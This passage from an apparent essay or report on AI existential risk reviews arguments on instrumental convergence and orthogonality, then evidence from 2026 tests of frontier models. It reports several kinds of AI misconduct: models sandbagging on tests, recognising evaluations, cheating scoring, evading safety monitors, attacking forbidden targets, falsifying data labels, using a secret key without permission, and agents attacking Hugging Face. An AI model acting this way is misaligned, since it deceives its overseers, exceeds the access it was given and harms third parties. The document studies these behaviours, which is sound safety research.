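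*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping goals. It argues that an agent does not act irrationally by abandoning a goal, because it no longer has that goal when its later actions fail to serve it. The obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal when it chooses whether to abandon it. For example, a parent who wants a child to finish school has a reason to avoid becoming someone who does not care whether the child does.

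### How much power would it seek?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own in an existential catastrophe.

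The argument for danger needs the last claim, but most of the support is for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want power without wanting to destroy all its rivals, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the people in them.

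These examples work because the thief and the state already care a little about others. They show that a little concern might prevent a catastrophe, but they offer no reassurance about an agent that has none. Thorstad replies that defenders of the argument must show that such agents are likely, and he thinks they have not. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would pose little threat to humanity.

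Thorstad also objects that Turner's theorems concern an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering humanity. He then reverses the result simply by replacing the single shutdown state with a large set of connected states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland replaced A in the fork with 100 end states, it would contain 100 of the 103 possible favourites, and by the same count going left would now be best for 97% of goals.

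A defender could accept this result, but then developers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it abandons the counting method, because it relies on knowing what the agent cares about. The result depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the end states, just as the result of Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine.

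The defender can still argue that money and computers lead to outcomes that differ in ways many real agents would care about, while counting sheep does not. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from real agents.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for danger changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They set it out as two premises and a conclusion:

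- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In the premise about control, "intelligence" seems to mean general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, only much greater. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal someone has supplied. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow if the two senses differ. They therefore test the argument using each sense in both premises.

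If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the premise about goals becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. A defender of the premise would have to claim that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, would choose not to, would never revise them, or would not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions.

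If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the premise about control becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but it has no information about the world beyond the board, so it has no way to escape control.

An agent's ability to reflect on a goal does not determine whether it will keep that goal. People usually judge one goal by other things they care about, so a person devoted to counting grains of sand might stop out of loneliness or a wish to help a relative. An agent that cared only about counting could reflect for a century and conclude only that it should count faster. The human examples show that reflection can change the goals of creatures that start with many of them, but not that it would lead every agent to care about people.

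Instrumental intelligence does not have to be narrow, as AlphaZero's is. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, and an agent that planned well in the real world would have to understand people. Müller and Cannon accept that this would seem to include understanding how people reason about ethics. But a con artist may understand a victim's feelings and use that knowledge to steal. If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals in many situations, including social ones, both premises of the argument can use the word in the same sense. The argument is then valid, although its defenders still have to show that such a system is likely and that people could not control it.

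Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they do not conclude that AI is safe.

### Would a rational agent come to care?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist might argue that a sufficiently rational agent would discover these truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. On this view, if it is true that human welfare matters, a superintelligence could not remain indifferent to it.

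Every step of this argument is open to doubt. The philosopher David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so an agent could believe that cruelty was wrong and not care. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* treats Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a narrower version of Hume's view. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs do motivate. A strong enough desire for something else might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them.

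Bostrom's main reply is that an agent can be intelligent without being fully rational. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at making plans and predicting their results. An AI that ignored moral truths could likewise be irrational but good at planning and prediction.

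The realist can insist that such an AI would not be fully rational. Bostrom can agree, because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do, and a system may be powerful without being fully rational. It is also unclear whether acting on the moral truth would be good for people. Müller and Cannon mention the possibility that the most ethical course would be to end the human species, though they doubt that anyone should call extinction a risk in that case.

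The dispute shows why the choice of standard matters to the argument about danger. Suppose examiners are judging the agent that wants only to calculate pi, and it plans brilliantly.

| What the standard requires | Verdict on the agent | What a pass shows about an agent's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at reaching goals | Highly intelligent | Nothing |
| Skill, and the ability to question its own goals | Depends on whether it can reflect | It can reconsider them, but might keep them |
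| Skill, and concern for what really matters | Fails | They are good, if the test can detect this |

The agent uses the same amount of electricity in every row. Under the last standard, every intelligent AI is benevolent by definition, but the examiners then have to find out what a system cares about before they can call it intelligent. They would make a serious mistake if they measured intelligence by the first standard and concluded that an intelligent AI must be benevolent, because only the last standard supports that conclusion.

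### Does training produce alien preferences?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will probably produce AI with goals indifferent to humans, because developers can select a network for how it behaves but cannot choose what it will come to want. They compare training with evolution, which favoured humans who left more descendants. A taste for sweet food helped because sweet food contained energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. An AI rewarded for helpful answers might similarly come to want something that merely accompanied those answers in training, and find a way to get it without helping anyone.

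Small systems have already made mistakes of this kind. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, and that broad training should make such mistakes rarer. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the instruction better than the tomato-watering agent did, but weaker evidence of what a model would do. Describing the right choice is easier than making it under pressure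 to succeed, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite their training.

In his review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading because developers, unlike evolution, have foresight. They can choose the training examples, try a model in many situations and correct the problems they find. Developers do have these advantages, but they lose some of them if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. MacAskill also objects that an AI with imperfect values would not necessarily want to take over.

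Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, takes the danger seriously and examines the attitudes behind the concern about it. His essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska until one killed him. Carlsmith takes this as a warning against assuming that a strange mind will return affection. He also thinks AI systems might be beings whose interests matter, and that people should be gentle towards them without being naive.

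Carlsmith argues that anyone who fears every mind with different values should also fear other people, because no two people have exactly the same values. If a small difference leads to disaster once an agent can reshape the whole world, that should hold for human agents too. Yet people who disagree about what matters mostly live together by respecting laws and boundaries and making compromises. An AI with strange goals might do the same. But an indifferent agent would have less reason to compromise once it was strong enough to take what it wanted, so the balance of power may matter as much as the agent's goals.

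### Do present models have consistent preferences?

Most of these arguments assume that an AI has goals that stay roughly the same from one situation to another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for such consistency. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, then used its choices to give each outcome a score, so that the outcome it chose usually had the higher score. This works only if the choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking matches all its choices. They found that larger, more capable models made more consistent choices.

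Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. As far as is known, nobody had trained it to hold such a view, which suggests that training can produce preferences that developers neither intended nor noticed.

The method may also create some of the preferences it measures. A person who has to choose between two films will name one even if they like neither. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes to a question's format can considerably change a model's apparent values, and that forcing a choice can exaggerate those values. A model's answers about imaginary lives may also differ from what it does when given tools and a task. Mazeika and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that large models answer hypothetical questions consistently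 than that they pursue goals.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how easily a model's apparent values can change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without disclosing the flaw. The examples said nothing about ethics or AI. Yet the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

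In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. That copy did not become broadly hostile, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. The apparent intention to deceive the user seems to have mattered.

Other researchers have since found the effect with different models and training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In some cases about 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion adjustable connections. Researchers at OpenAI found that an internal pattern, which they associated with a "toxic persona", helped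 control the behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

These results support the worry that training can change a model in unintended ways, but they give much less support to the idea that the changed model will be alien or indifferent to humans. The altered models sounded like villains from human stories, which fits the persona selection model better than the Shoggoth view. They talked about enslaving people, which an indifferent agent would have no particular reason to do. The quick repair is also encouraging, but it shows only that developers can correct a fault they have noticed.

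### Coherent goals or a hot mess?

When an AI fails, it might be consistently pursuing the wrong goal or not consistently pursuing any goal. Hägele and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

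An invented example shows the calculation. Three models each estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and each tries twice.

| Answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 and 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were less coherent in several experiments. The researchers suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

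This is a useful challenge to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect more capable systems to pursue their goals more effectively. It may be compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' findings despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies measure different things. A model could rank imaginary outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long programming task.

Incoherence in a model's answers does not rule out a coherent goal either. A burglar might try the door one night, a window the next and the roof on the third. An observer who recorded only the method would find a lot of variance, even though the aim was always the same. Bias is also an imperfect sign of a goal, because a model can make the same arithmetical mistake every time without having the wrong answer as its goal.

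## What do today's capability tests reveal about the danger?

A capability test can show that an AI system is able to do serious harm, but not that it would. To judge the danger, people also need to know how the system behaves when it has a chance to cause harm, who is using it and what would stop it. Researchers also test behaviour, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of runs, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

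### From capability to risk

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the evidence about danger into means (the harmful actions an AI system could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR used these categories to assess whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against countermeasures.

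A capability score is mainly evidence of what a system can do. A low score can be very reassuring, because a system that cannot find security flaws cannot exploit them, whatever its goals. But it is reassuring only if the model did its best on the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers told it to. If the score is high, any argument that the system is safe has to rely on its motives and its opportunities to do harm.

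According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models' success rate on tests of self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to do this spontaneously. It also warns that its results are not a forecast, because its tests leave out some of the factors that determine real-world impact.

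The motive can also come from a person. If a criminal persuades a model to write code to attack a bank's computers, the model's own goals hardly matter.

### Danger without general intelligence

Assessing danger doesn't require deciding whether a system is AGI. According to AISI, by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions but still had trouble designing a small ring of DNA from start to finish. The second result might count against the models in a test of general intelligence, but someone assessing danger would look at each ability separately and ask what a person or an agent could do with it.

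Computer intrusion is probably the clearest case. A program that could break into hospitals and power stations would be dangerous even if it could not remember yesterday's conversation or count coffee mugs in a picture. Some weaknesses would limit the harm. For example, an agent that kept losing track of its plan could not run a long attack alone. But a human accomplice could make up for many of these weaknesses.

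### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for individual dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

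- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

Neither condition mentions AGI or the model's goals. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

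The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, but the published expert assessments cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the results would extend to other systems. It decided they would, which was the cautious choice because it required stronger safeguards.

The designation did not prevent the release, which began two days later. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards against criminals misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and added automatic monitoring that can stop a task. It concluded that a more capable model could be safe enough to sell because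 it behaved better and worked under tighter controls. That conclusion depends on the quality of the tests of Astra's behaviour and controls.

### Testing what a model would do

A propensity test gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. In one of OpenAI's tests, models attempted hacking tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible. They could also get the answer by attacking an easier target, but doing so was outside the task. The table compares this result with others from the same system card.

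| Situation | What counted as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor blocks a command | Retrying it or getting round the monitor | 5% | 0% |
| A very hard hacking task, with a forbidden easier target | Attacking the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges improper acts | Following its instructions | 52% | 0% |
| A warning or access restriction at work | Trying to get round it | 64% | 19% |
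| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | An unauthorised or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the percentages are not estimates of how often either model misbehaves in normal use. But they are good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in these situations. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

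One of AISI's tests, also described in the card, shows why the warning was needed. Astra faced difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In OpenAI's hacking test, Astra had never attacked the forbidden target. A small change in the situation or the instructions can evidently greatly change how often a model misbehaves.

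### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent runs. If its true rate of harmful acts were 1% per run, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be even lower. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. When every run is clean, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of this bound.

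| Runs without a harmful act | 95% upper bound per run | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a company that has seen 300 clean runs cannot rule out about 100 harmful acts in the next 10,000 uses. That might be tolerable if the acts were misleading messages, but not if even one were a successful attack on a power grid. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

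Apollo Research found a failure about this rare in Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. That puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.015%, but only for that task with those prompts.

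The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. If examiners run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the model always acts the same way in a given scenario, they have only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it would misbehave is then about 26%.

Testers can cover more situations by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding work and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step, with another program simulating the results of their actions. Its automatic monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission. Astra's rate was about six in 10,000, not counting any misbehaviour the monitor missed.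 OpenAI also cautions that work inside the company differs from other people's use of the model.

### When a model recognises the test

An upper bound from testing applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives a reason to doubt this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models.

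This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they think about being tested unprompted. To study that, researchers usually look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports significantly higher rates for Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, than for its earlier models. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%.

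The real rates may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic makes the same point about Claude Mythos 5. Such cases will be harder to find as models' reasoning becomes less readable.

Suppose a model recognises half of its 300 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 runs would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour would rise from 1% to 2%. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves in real use.

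Awareness of being tested does not always change a model's behaviour, and it can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may act carelessly because it expects no real consequences. In AISI's hacking test, Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. However, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal patterns associated with awareness changed the model's safety-related behaviour, so awareness affects at least some results.

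OpenAI tried to account for test awareness in its replay of staff work. Astra's reasoning mentioned testing in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models. On tasks where neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Expressed awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but the comparison cannot rule out awareness that neither model wrote down.

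Because it had only three days for its tests and the rate of awareness was high, Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. An online essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, goes further and argues that Astra may be faking good behaviour. A clean test record neither refutes nor supports that suspicion. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's tests in more measured terms, arguing that some of the safety verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. It adds that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

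### When a model breaks the rules of the test

Models can also interfere with a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried to break the rules of its tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 directed much of their effort at how their own test would be scored.

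To keep control of a standard, examiners therefore have to protect the scoring process as well as the questions. Even when they catch the cheating, they may not reach a clear verdict, as with METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Rule-breaking does not by itself show that a system has alien goals. Students cheat in exams for the ordinary reason that they want good marks. Developers reward models for passing tests, so a model may have learned to pass them by whatever means work, or it may have misunderstood the rules. A power-seeking agent of the kind the instrumental convergence thesis predicts might cheat too, so cheating alone cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could learn more by removing the reward for a high score and checking whether the agent still pursued the same aim.

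The agents' behaviour shows that they gave too little weight to limits people had set. That is a serious fault even if the motive is familiar, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack whether the agents wanted a good score or something no human could understand.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that AGI is a vague term that helps technology companies avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. They note that definitions tend to suit whoever proposes them, such as OpenAI and Microsoft's threshold of $100 billion in profit. They say promises of AGI persuade politicians to expect software to solve problems such as homelessness, and helped to justify a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the US. They argue that warnings about a hostile superintelligence, too, direct attention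 to an imagined future. They advise people who hear such promises or warnings to ask what social or political problems these might be covering up.

This is a strong objection to basing policy on AGI. The Critical designation avoids the term but still leaves a lot of power with OpenAI, which wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had met it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. A company may also benefit from announcing that its product is dangerously powerful.

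The objection is weaker against evidence about particular capabilities. A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true, and outsiders can check whether a reported software flaw exists. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs that are good only at predicting words, but a hospital cannot learn from this description whether such a program could break into its computers. The attack on Hugging Face was also a present harm to a real company. Legal duties to report incidents and admit independent auditors would help with such attacks and with many of the harms that concern Hanna and Bender. Attention and money are limited, though, so they are still right to ask who benefits from a warning.

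### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal although both transformed society. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argue that the concept of intelligence has confused the debate and should be separated into capability and power. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

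The distinction between capability and power helps in judging danger. A model that knows how to transfer money has no power over an account until somebody gives it access. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on control roughly matches METR's category of opportunity, and it points to practical measures such as limiting an agent's permissions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Such tests are similarly limited in predicting the harm a model will do.

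Capability and power are harder to separate in computer intrusion, because an agent that can break into systems can gain access that nobody gave it. At Hugging Face, the agents' capability gave them power over another company's computers. People did regain control, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but only after the attack.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI would not be a mere continuation of earlier technologies just because its effects were gradual. She is right, since a technology can spread slowly and still become hard to control. She also rejects the assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The evidence from 2026 on this is mixed. OpenAI strengthened its controls with largely familiar methods, such as isolating computers and restricting access, but it reports that monitoring a model's reasoning,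 one of its main methods, is becoming less effective.

Another reply, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. The reply casts doubt on calling such systems normal. Whatever the label, executives who could no longer judge the AI's advice would be involved in decisions without really controlling them.
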